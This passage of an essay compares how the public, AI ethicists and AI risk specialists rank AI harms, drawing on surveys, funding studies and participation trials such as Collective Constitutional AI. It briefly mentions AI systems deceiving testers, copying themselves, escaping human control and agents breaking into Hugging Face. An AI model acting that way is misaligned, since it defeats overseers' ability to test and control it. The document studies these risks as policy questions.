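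The public survey had better coverage. Pew interviewed extra Hispanic men, Black men and Asian adults, then reduced the weight of their answers so that they didn't distort the national figures. Racial and ethnic groups showed mostly modest differences on whose views AI design reflects. Black and white Americans seem to have fairly similar opinions about this, even though they don't face the same risk of being harmed by a biased system.

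### What specialists in AI risk put first

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 people who, unlike most AI experts, study AI's dangers for a living. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

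The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. When the specialists chose the three that worried them most over the next five years, five came out on top:

1. weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent of the panel);
2. the concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits (23.5 percent);
3. disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale (22.1 percent);
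4. the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 percent);
5. dangerous capabilities in AI systems, such as deception or copying themselves (21.6 percent).

The panel agreed only weakly, as nearly three-quarters of its members left out even the most popular choice. The list includes concerns from both sides of the dispute. AI safety researchers have long worried about weapons and dangerous capabilities, and the concentration of power was one of the main complaints Timnit Gebru and her co-authors made when they criticised the pause letter in 2023.

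The specialists also estimated how severe each risk would be. They rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Saeri and colleagues then averaged the answers. These risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments carried on as they were:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
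|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Assuming companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, it put only five above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. None of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

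In these figures, "catastrophe" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A wave of fraud that killed nobody could therefore qualify, so the figures can't be compared with estimates of the chance of human extinction. They also can't be added together, because one event could fall under several headings.

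Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panelists had no proven record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Specialists may also see the risk they chose to study as serious. The number of people qualified to rate each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for systems whose workings nobody can explain.

### Where discrimination came

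Unfair discrimination was not among the panel's top five, either as a concern or by average severity. The specialists may have thought other dangers more serious, but the result also reflects how Saeri and colleagues set up the study.

Comparing different kinds of harm required a common scale. On that scale, "widespread to institutionalized discrimination" is on the same level as 1 to 99 deaths, or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Apartheid-like conditions" are one level higher, alongside a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Discrimination counts as catastrophic only if it becomes systemic oppression across the world.

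Many people would reject these equivalences. A South African who lived under apartheid might be astonished to find it on the same level as a company losing half a billion dollars. Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels may not be equivalent, and they had to set the thresholds somewhere. But expertise in AI doesn't help anyone decide how large a financial loss would be as bad as apartheid. The panel's estimates combine judgements about what will happen with values the researchers chose beforehand.

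For example, one panellist who researches fairness expected biased systems in hiring, credit, insurance and healthcare to cause systemic discrimination against millions of people. The panellist gave a 70 percent chance of "substantial" harm and a 30 percent chance of "severe" harm. That gives an average severity of 3.3, slightly below the five highest-ranked risks, and a zero chance of catastrophe. Based on this answer, a policymaker who ranked risks by their chance of catastrophe would put discrimination at the bottom, although the panellist was sure it would do serious damage.

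How a survey divides risks into categories also affects their ranking. Saeri and colleagues listed unfair discrimination separately from systems that work less well for some groups than for others. A specialist worried about both had to use two of their three choices on them, and the votes of those who chose only one were divided between the two categories. Weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap, so votes for catastrophic risks could have been divided in the same way, but enough people chose each for both to reach the top five.

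The scores were also very close, with only 0.05 of a point between the first and fifth risks by severity. Unsafe use of AI and overreliance on it came eighth among the panel's concerns but only twentieth by severity. A government would do better to treat the results as a rough grouping than to fund work on the risks in strict order.

### Who was on the panel

Panel members needed either at least two years' experience in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, a policy institute or a government agency, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Nearly all had the work experience, and 84 percent met both conditions.

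Under these rules, people could qualify through professional knowledge but not through what they had learned by living with an AI system. A mother who had spent six years proving that a fraud program wronged her could not have joined on that basis, however well she understood the program. Some of the specialists may have suffered discrimination or lost work to AI themselves, but Saeri and colleagues did not publish figures on this.

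The panel was 68 percent male. Of the 211 members who named a region, 79 percent came from Europe or North America. Seventeen came from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa, too few to represent the continent's views.

Almost half of the panelists who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine people, or 4 percent, worked at companies developing the most advanced AI. Advocates of expert authority who cite the study are therefore relying mainly on academics and other researchers. This makes the results harder to dismiss as the AI industry's view of its own products, but they can't show what the people training the models think.

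### Exposed but not responsible

The specialists also judged who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it. They considered AI users and *affected stakeholders*, meaning people subject to AI decisions, highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. But they gave affected stakeholders only minimal or moderate responsibility, and assigned most of it to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, calls this a "responsibility gap".

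The gap is not in itself surprising or unfair. Airline passengers are more exposed to a crash than the engineers who design the plane, but nobody expects passengers to inspect it. One panellist warned that making affected people responsible could add to the harm, since they lack the power to prevent it. But companies may take too few precautions when other people suffer most of the consequences. In aviation, regulation and liability help to prevent this, but Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalent rules for AI weak or missing.

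The panel judged who ought to act on a risk, who could do so and who helped to cause it. It was not asked who should decide which risks come first, so its judgments don't show that affected people should have little say in setting priorities.

### Questions the surveys leave open

Neither the practitioner survey nor the Pew survey made the public choose between present harms and extinction. Pew's participants could say they were very worried about everything. The Delphi panel did have to choose from a list that included both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, but all its members were specialists. So these studies can't show which of the regulator's two teams the public would fund. Combining their answers can't show this either, because Jakesch and colleagues asked about values, Pew about hopes and worries, and Saeri and colleagues about probabilities and damage.

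They also reveal little about the people whom AI systems have already harmed. Researchers can easily record race and gender, but neither shows whether someone has lost an income to a faulty program. Even a large national survey would include few such people. If one American adult in a thousand had lost an income this way, a sample of 5,410 would contain about five. To find out what these people would put first, researchers would have to seek them out, perhaps through welfare advisers or legal clinics, and would then hear mostly from those who had realised something was wrong and asked for help.

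Both comparisons with the public leave out people outside the United States. Jakesch and colleagues suspect that surveys beyond the Western world would show even more disagreement about values, but they had no data to test this.

The public and the specialists may also have changed their minds since these studies. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed another 5,023 American adults in June 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Delphi panel finished its work in November 2025.

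Even a perfect survey would only measure what people think. Discrimination would not become acceptable if most people ranked it last. Jakesch and colleagues make the same point about their own results. They offer them as a prompt for developers to explain their choices, especially choices that go against what most people want.

The Delphi specialists could also read one another's reasons and revise their answers over three months, while members of the public answered alone and without preparation. This could explain some of the difference between specialists and everyone else. A fairer comparison would give ordinary people the same time, information and chance to argue before asking them what should come first.

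## Does each side's account of AI risk serve its own interests?

Most people who rank the risks of AI have something to gain if others accept their ranking. A company that warns of superhuman AI draws attention to the power of its products, and a sociologist who warns of biased software may win a grant to study it. Each side points this out about the other and often treats it as a refutation. Many of the facts they cite are correct, but working out what those facts imply takes care.

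### Who gains from warnings of catastrophe?

When a company says its next model might escape human control, it implies that the model will be extraordinarily capable, which may appeal to investors. TIME quotes Timnit Gebru complaining that many people want to "imagine the machine is sentient and that there are no humans involved". She thinks this helps hide the industry's dependence on badly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* (2026), the researcher danah boyd describes AI as a political and economic project. In her view, the people who fund and develop it rely on networks of power and wealth and want to preserve them.

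A warning can also lead to rules that large companies find easy to meet. Suppose a law required every developer of advanced models to spend $5 million a year on tests and audits. A company with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford this, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank might give up. The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei wants and the outside auditors in the White House accord cost money in the same way.

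The charge that AI companies support regulation to protect themselves from competitors fits some proposals better than others. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks that Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have applied to most start-ups. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Companies that expected the bill to protect them from competitors would probably have welcomed it, though they may still prefer rules they write themselves.

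Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares SB 1047 with the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls safety a *boundary object*, an idea that different groups can use to work together without agreeing on what it means. This vagueness has political uses. Wang argues that American limits on chip exports are mostly about competition with China, but become safety measures once people fear what would happen if China built the most powerful AI first. The rivalry may make a catastrophe more likely, and Wang complains that nobody discusses this trade-off when officials present the policy as a matter of survival.

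The charge of self-interest extends to donors too. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated decisions, notes that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. The group objects that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes it seem more urgent than democratic governance, environmental limits or holding companies to account.

### The history of an idea and the habits of a community

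Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the name *TESCREAL* for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology that transforms humanity or carries it into space. "Rationalism" here means an online community that tries to reason better, and many of its members worry about AI.

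Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why companies are trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. Their DAIR research page, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will soon bring utopia, for a price that Sam Altman reportedly put at seven trillion dollars. In their paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they trace the values behind the goal of building AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

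Torres also distrusts AI safety researchers who call for a slowdown. According to Häggström, Torres thinks these researchers share their roots with the accelerationists and will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they can control it. Häggström finds some support for this in the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement but kept racing. But he considers AI ethics and AI safety natural allies against the accelerationists, since both want developers to be cautious.

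Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had called the replacement of humans by machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he added in the same sentence that these were already happening and that people had to confront them urgently. Häggström says they left out this addition, without which Hinton sounds indifferent to present harms.

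Gebru and Torres make one argument in their abstract that doesn't depend on history. They argue that nobody can properly test whether an AGI is safe, because nobody has specified everything it is supposed to do. An engineer can test a car's brakes, by contrast, because she knows what brakes are for. Many people who fear a catastrophe would agree that an AGI can't be properly tested, and would give this as the reason for their fear.

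Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked at the community rather than its ancestry. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they study its *epistemic culture*, meaning the habits and institutions through which a group produces what it regards as knowledge. They describe how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and four ways in which members develop and spread these ideas:

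- career advice and online forums;
- forecasts about AI;
- research papers;
- prize competitions.

A student might read on a forum that AI is the world's most pressing problem, take career advice from an organisation that agrees, enter an essay competition whose judges agree, and then work with some of them. She could be right at every stage, but her agreement with her new colleagues would be weak evidence that they are right, because people who disagreed would probably have left along the way. The abstract of a talk by Ahmed at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, notes that members of the AI safety community have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas will continue to reach decision-makers. A podcast summary, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, is blunter and describes a community propped up by a sense of urgency that it reproduces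 itself, much of it rooted in American hostility to China.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their work can't show that AI safety is more uniform than AI ethics or unrelated professions such as cardiology. Other professions also have career advisers, favourite publications and prizes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a more specific criticism, that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its weaknesses. One such strength is review by strangers who don't share an author's assumptions. The fear of AI catastrophe is also older than the companies and donors who now benefit from it. Wang quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the catastrophe of machine dominance would come nearer as machines became more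 efficient.

### Who pays for research on fairness?

In 1954 American tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protected public health. They set up a council that spent over $130 million on independent research. The council funded plenty of good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. It preferred basic cancer research and work that might blame lung disease on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

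In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) ask whether technology companies influence AI ethics through their financial ties to academics. They looked up every tenure-track computer scientist at four leading universities: Toronto, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Berkeley. Forty-nine of them had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 (58 percent) had received grants or awards directly from a large technology company. When they also counted past jobs, internships and support for graduate study, the number with a financial tie rose to 32 (97 percent).

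These percentages leave out 16 professors who had published too little about their funding. The share with direct funding would be 39 percent if none of the 16 had taken company grants and 71 percent if all had. Company money wasn't peculiar to ethics, since the share among all AI researchers at these universities with known funding was also 58 percent, the same as among those working on ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that four elite departments don't represent all academics, and they don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. Historians know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits exposed their documents, and nobody has obtained a comparable archive from the technology industry.

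A professor who hopes for a grant from Google has a reason to play down the harm that Google does, so company funding can't explain why AI ethicists criticise companies so much. This study is therefore a poor reason to discount everything they say, though people sometimes cite it as one. Funding might explain which criticisms researchers prefer. Abdalla and Abdalla think it encourages them to treat fairness as a mathematical problem with a technical solution, because a company can adopt a better formula without giving up a profitable product.

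### The Pymetrics audit

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is the leading AI ethics conference. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) lists Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI among the conference's 2021 sponsors, alongside charitable foundations. At least nine members of the steering committee worked for technology firms, and nobody on the executive committee came from a civil rights or activist group. The paper also mentions a reception that Facebook held in Barcelona in 2020.

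Their main example is a paper that FAccT published in 2021. Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants, let researchers from Northeastern University inspect its source code. It also paid them, agreed in advance which questions they would examine, and supplied four of the paper's eight authors, including its chief executive. The researchers tested the software against an American guideline called the four-fifths rule. For example, if half of the men who apply pass, at least 40 percent of the women must pass too. The software met this standard, and Pymetrics then advertised it as "independently audited".

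The researchers disclosed all of this in the published paper and reported that the company had not altered their methods or results. Young and colleagues accept that a different team might have reached the same conclusion, but they doubt anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They also object that the four-fifths rule is a narrow definition of fairness. FAccT's reviewers couldn't easily have spotted the conflict of interest, because the conference hid the authors' names from them to prevent favouritism.

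Medicine offers better evidence of how sponsors affect research. Young and colleagues cite a review by Sergio Sismondo, who found that trials paid for by drug companies are more likely to favour the sponsor's product. The methods are often rigorous, and the bias comes from other choices, such as which results to publish and how to interpret them. Two studies of medical society meetings found that every industry-sponsored contribution favoured the sponsor. Computer science has no comparable body of evidence. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that earlier studies come mainly from medicine and public health, and little research covers sponsorship across a whole discipline.

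FAccT's own members worry about this. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) reports an anonymous survey of 60 authors, reviewers and organisers. Industry influence was a major theme, although some respondents defended the "many good researchers" who work at companies. For *Taking Stock at FAccT* (2026), Dudy, Simson and Long invited the community in 2025 to vote on statements about what the conference is and should be. The 128 voters were equivalent to about 6.5 percent of the conference's main Slack channel, and nobody knows how representative they were.

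A conference completely controlled by its sponsors would be unlikely to publish papers attacking them. Young and colleagues reply that critics who take part lend the conference their credibility and help it present corporate research as equally authoritative. That may happen, but if rejecting a critical paper and publishing it are both signs of corporate control, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the charge.

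### Whose lives do the researchers study?

AI ethics researchers often criticise the technology industry for treating Americans as if they were everybody. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) found the same habit in their own field. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They examined 416 papers from the FAccT conference's first five years, of which 128 used data about people whose countries they could identify. In 84 percent of those 128, all the people were from Western countries, which have less than 12 percent of the world's population. In 63 percent, all were from the United States.

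Convenience explains much of this, since about 70 percent of the papers used only existing datasets, often the same few. Twenty-three papers used a set of American income records, 21 used the COMPAS criminal justice data, and 13 used a set of German credit records. Studies in which researchers gathered their own data through interviews or surveys were slightly more varied.

The figures describe the people in the data, not the researchers or attendees. Many of the papers dealt with Black, Hispanic or Native American communities, so the dominance of American data doesn't mean they ignored poor people. But it weakens any claim by the field to speak for affected people worldwide. A lender in Kano could wrong thousands of traders without the harm appearing in the data that most of these researchers use. AI safety faces a similar criticism, since the risk specialists in the Delphi study also came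 mostly from Europe and North America.

### Politics and the desire for power

Häggström suspects that politics helps to explain why some AI ethicists dismiss existential risk. Many of them, he writes, interpret social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups. A disaster that killed everyone equally would not fit this view, so they may accept weak arguments that it won't happen. He adds that speakers who routinely open lectures with a joke about the Terminator films may come to believe that the whole subject is silly. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. He also criticises his own side, because in his opinion AI safety researchers have put people off by talking about generations thousands of years away instead of saying that AI might kill their listeners within years.

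About half of the practitioners surveyed leaned liberal, which gives some support to his description of the field's politics. But his explanation depends on his claim that ethicists rarely explain why they reject existential risk, and that the reasons they do give tend to be unsound. Richards and his co-authors published several reasons in 2023. Some were poor, but their point about how much a machine would need human labour deserved an answer before anyone discussed their psychology, and it got one.

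Each side also has a professional interest in its account. Governments will need more machine learning engineers if the main danger is a model with the wrong goals, and more lawyers and sociologists if it is an unjust welfare system that has been automated. People tend to think that the problems they know how to study are important, and they may be right, since many chose their subject because they thought it was important.

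The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders claim in the title of their essay on Schneier on Security that the three factions "all crave power". In the version called *AI Risks* (2023), they acknowledge that some people are genuinely alarmed by chatbots and deepfake videos, and say that others are after business revenue. Anyone who wants a law passed needs power, including campaigners with excellent reasons. Because the charge applies equally to every faction, it can't help a reader choose between them, but it is a reason not to let one of them set the whole agenda.

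### When does it matter who is speaking?

People commit the *genetic fallacy* when they treat the origin of a belief as proof that it is false. The statistician Karl Pearson, who devised the chi-squared test in 1900, was a committed eugenicist. Septiandri and colleagues used his test in their study of AI ethics, and Pearson's opinions don't make their arithmetic wrong. If the values behind AGI do descend from eugenics, that doesn't show whether an advanced model can deceive its testers. Even if Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had started their audit of facial analysis programs for political reasons, the programs would still have made the same mistakes.

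Companies also question research because of who funded it. Google once questioned critical research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival, had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla note the irony that Google had adopted their own view of industry funding. But someone would still have had to check the research to find out whether its criticism was correct.

A speaker's interests matter when others can't check what she says. If an engineer publishes a test that shows a model deceiving people, and other laboratories can repeat it, her salary soon becomes irrelevant. But if she says she has seen alarming results that she can't share, listeners have to rely on her honesty and judgement. This is why Alvin Goldman included interests among the things a novice should consider when choosing between experts. Much of what the public hears about advanced AI can't be checked, because the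 companies keep their evidence private.

A claim's origins also matter when it contains a value judgement. People who define existential risk as the loss of a vast future, a definition that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised, are partly describing what they value. Someone who learns where that definition came from has good reason to ask whether they share those values.

### A warning and a shelved product

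An example with invented figures can show how an interest affects testimony. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, so before anyone has spoken, the chance that a particular model is dangerous is 10 percent. Suppose also that companies would issue a public warning about 80 percent of the dangerous models and, because a warning makes a product sound powerful, about 60 percent of the safe ones. They would shelve 30 percent of profitable products that were dangerous, but only 3 percent of those that were safe.

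| What the company does | Dangerous models (of 100) | Safe models (of 900) | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 80 | 540 | 80 ÷ 620 = 13% |
| Shelves the product | 30 | 27 | 30 ÷ 57 = 53% |

The warning barely changes the estimate because companies in this example nearly always warn when there is a danger but also often warn when there is none. Shelving the product is far better evidence because a company loses money by doing it and so rarely does it without a reason. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the behaviour is when the danger is real. That ratio is 80 to 60, or about 1.3, for the warning and 30 to 3, or 10, for shelving.

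It would also be a mistake to ignore a self-interested warning completely. In the example, the warning raised the estimate from 10 to 13 percent. If the company had said nothing, the estimate should have fallen to about 5 percent, since 20 dangerous models and 360 safe ones would have come without a warning. Anyone who concludes that a danger is unreal because a company profits from mentioning it must assume that companies are more likely to warn about a safe model than about a dangerous one.

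Much of the dispute over corporate warnings is about the 60 percent figure, the share of safe models that companies warn about. Those who regard warnings as advertising think this share is high. Those who take warnings seriously reply that they frighten customers and attract regulators, so no sensible company would issue one without good reason. If companies warned about only 10 percent of safe models, a model that drew a warning would have a 47 percent chance of being dangerous. Researchers could estimate the true share by examining old warnings about models that are now well understood.

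Shelving needs the same scrutiny, because a company might cancel a product that is late, expensive to run or worse than a competitor's and then give safety as the reason. If that happened to 15 percent of safe models, shelving would raise the estimate only to 18 percent.

By this standard, the chief executives who signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023 provided little evidence, because signing committed them to nothing. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is stronger evidence, since evaluators might report something embarrassing. But the company gives up less by keeping this promise than it would by cancelling a product, and the promise may help it win the trust of customers and officials.

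### The same test for academics and campaigners

Academics need publications and grants, even if they don't sell AI models. An AI ethics researcher who spends a year testing a hiring program can publish a paper if she finds discrimination, but may have wasted the year if she finds none. Suppose researchers announce discrimination in 80 percent of the programs that have it and, through bad luck or wishful analysis, in 40 percent of those that don't. If 10 percent of all programs discriminate, an announcement raises the chance that a particular program does to only 18 percent. Safety researchers who look for deception in language models have the same incentive to favor positive findings, and so do donors who want to hear that their grants were well spent. In both fields, other people can often repeat the work, and a successful repetition is much stronger evidence than the first announcement.

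Company funding can make a favorable audit weaker evidence that a product is fair. Suppose 10 percent of hiring programs discriminate, and independent auditors clear 90 percent of the fair programs and 10 percent of the discriminatory ones. The chance that a cleared program discriminates is then about 1 percent. If a company pays the auditors and rules out certain tests, so that half of the discriminatory programs get through, that chance rises to about 6 percent. An audit like the one at Pymetrics can therefore be honest and worth having without justifying the word "independently" in an advertisement. If company-funded auditors publicly condemn their sponsor's product, however, their findings deserve close attention.

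Campaigners are the easiest to predict, because an organisation founded to oppose a danger will probably keep warning about it whether or not the danger is real. If it would issue a warning 95 percent of the time when the danger is real and 90 percent of the time when it isn't, the warning would raise a reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. This applies to groups that campaign against extinction as well as those that campaign against biased software. The evidence these groups collect, such as documents, test results and testimony from people who lost their benefits, gives supporters a better basis for judging them.

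Both academics and campaigners sometimes say things that go against their own interests. When Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote about the dangers of large language models, they worked for a company that was building them, and Gebru lost her job in the dispute that followed. An outside professor would have risked less by writing the same paper. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that Microsoft had corrected most of its program's errors on darker-skinned women, which helped Microsoft. The finding also helped Raji and Buolamwini, because the improvement showed that their audits worked.

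### What nobody pays to find out

The tobacco council rarely needed false research, because it could fund accurate studies of cell biology and leave the effects of cigarettes to others. A reader could have checked every paper, found no errors, and still misjudged what scientists should worry about. Setting priorities means choosing which questions to study, so interests can do more damage to priorities than to any single finding.

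A shortage of computing power adds to the problem in AI. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of language-processing research, points out that researchers with little money can't work on some problems unless they collaborate with industry. Similarly, Abdalla and Abdalla write that academics who want to examine a company's secret systems must first accept a conflict of interest. They suggest laws forcing companies to give unaffiliated researchers access.

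Critics of industry funding have proposed other remedies. Young and colleagues want a public register of who funds each laboratory and department, because researchers often don't know who funds their work. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) accepts that companies may fund an area of research, provided that reviewers independent of them choose the projects without knowing who applied. It also recommends that universities stop counting industry grants as a measure of an academic's performance.

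A register would show readers when nobody independent had studied a question, but someone would still have to pay for the study. Public money is the obvious source, but governments have their own interests too. One government, for example, announced that its AI Security Institute would not focus on bias.

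## What has happened when the public or affected groups were given a say?

In the main trials so far, ordinary people have had some influence on how chatbots answer questions, but no power over what AI companies build or which dangers they deal with first. The companies, or organisations working with them, usually chose the participants and the questions, and the companies decided what to do with the answers.

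Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation, published a scale in 1969 that makes such trials easier to compare. Her *ladder of citizen participation* has eight rungs, in three groups:

- *manipulation* and *therapy*, in which officials try to win people over or correct their attitudes;
- *informing*, *consultation* and *placation*, in which people receive information, give opinions or get a few seats on a committee, while officials still decide;
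- *partnership*, *delegated power* and *citizen control*, in which people share decisions with officials, hold most of the authority or run the programme themselves.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) quotes Arnstein's warning that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Arnstein's ladder of participation measures only how much power people have, so a trial that ranks low may still lead to a sensible decision, and people who control a programme can run it badly.

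### A thousand Americans rank the risks

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that tries to involve the public in decisions about technology, asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most in making AI safe. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) explains that participants voted for the statement they preferred in each pair they saw and could add their own. CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote 44, including all of the top five. The top statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and that relying on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The Citizens Foundation concludes that the public expanded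 the experts' agenda instead of merely approving it.

CIP then sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, so participants cared more about controlling AI than about any particular harm. Misuse came fourth, "advanced AI" (systems that take over or develop survival instincts) came sixth, and "diversity and inclusion" (unequal treatment of different groups) came eighth.

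This trial came closest of all these to asking ordinary people to weigh catastrophic harms against distributional ones, and they ranked the catastrophic harms higher. But the evidence is weak. Each category's score is an average over statements with different wording, so a few badly worded statements could lower it. The categories also don't match the two sides of the dispute, since "misuse" included both scams and biological weapons, and inequality fell under a separate heading for social and economic effects.

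The participants also voted without hearing evidence or one another's reasons, so the ranking can't show what they would have put first after a discussion. Six of them later met OpenAI at a roundtable, where they talked mainly about overreliance. One woman compared chatbots to GPS, which has made people stop memorising routes, and said she could see herself "falling into that same trap". These six volunteers can't represent the other 994 participants, and nobody asked them whether to prioritise bias or extinction.

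CIP also removed statements that it thought nobody could act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. It did this because it wanted to find out which tests researchers should develop for language models. As a result, participants couldn't vote for stopping AI, although that is also a possible priority.

OpenAI replied that it agreed better tests of overreliance were needed, and listed work already under way, but it didn't name any decision it had changed. Participants had helped set an agenda, which is more than the other trials allowed, but because the company was free to ignore it, this counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

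### A constitution from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and CIP also trained a model on rules from the public. Anthropic already used *Constitutional AI*, a method in which a model compares answers to a prompt and learns to prefer those that best fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic had written the constitution for its Claude models itself, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults supplied an alternative.

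The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company's tools did not allow selection by race. The organisers also excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because earlier pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was reasonable for a trial about chatbots but would be a serious flaw in one about AI's harms, because a program can cut off the benefits of someone who has never heard of generative AI.

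Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which the organisers reduced to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions. They also removed a demand that AI report illegal activity, because a new constitution can't give a model the means to do so.

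To choose among the rest, the organisers used software that divided the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. They scored each statement by multiplying its estimated support in the two groups:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The cut-off was about 0.72. If group A has 650 members and group B has 350, a statement with 95 percent support in A and 60 percent in B has 83 percent support overall, but it scores only 0.57 and drops out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the method because written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the hidden choices of paid raters, but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring reduces this problem for the smaller group, but it doesn't help ten people in the sample who have been harmed by a faulty program unless they vote so differently from everyone else that the software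 makes them a separate group.

The scoring also favours rules that hardly anyone objects to. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, point out that the scoring eliminated controversial questions, such as whether a model should put individual or collective good first. Setting priorities largely means answering such questions.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions. They scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public's version and 72.4 percent for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent).

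The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. For example, if a story mentions an old man and a young one and the question is who forgot a password, the fair answer is that there is no way to tell.

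This was a modest gain on artificial questions, and comparing only two models can't show how much the scores would vary if Anthropic repeated the training. Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle. The model trained on the public's wishes reflected Americans' political opinions less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, as the public had in effect asked it to.

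The trial had a small effect on Anthropic's products. According to the model card published with Claude 3 in March 2024, the company added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's actual constitution. That is more than many consultations achieve, but Anthropic alone decided which principle to keep. Participants had no say in whether the company should develop the model, what data it should use or who could buy it. The trial therefore belongs on the consultation rung, or at most the placation rung.

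### Focus groups with marginalised communities

A nationally representative sample contains few people from any one disadvantaged group. For *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind researchers instead recruited from specific groups. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held eight online focus groups with 44 people living in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latino, 11 African American and 12 Southeast Asian participants. Each person received $150 for about two hours' work.

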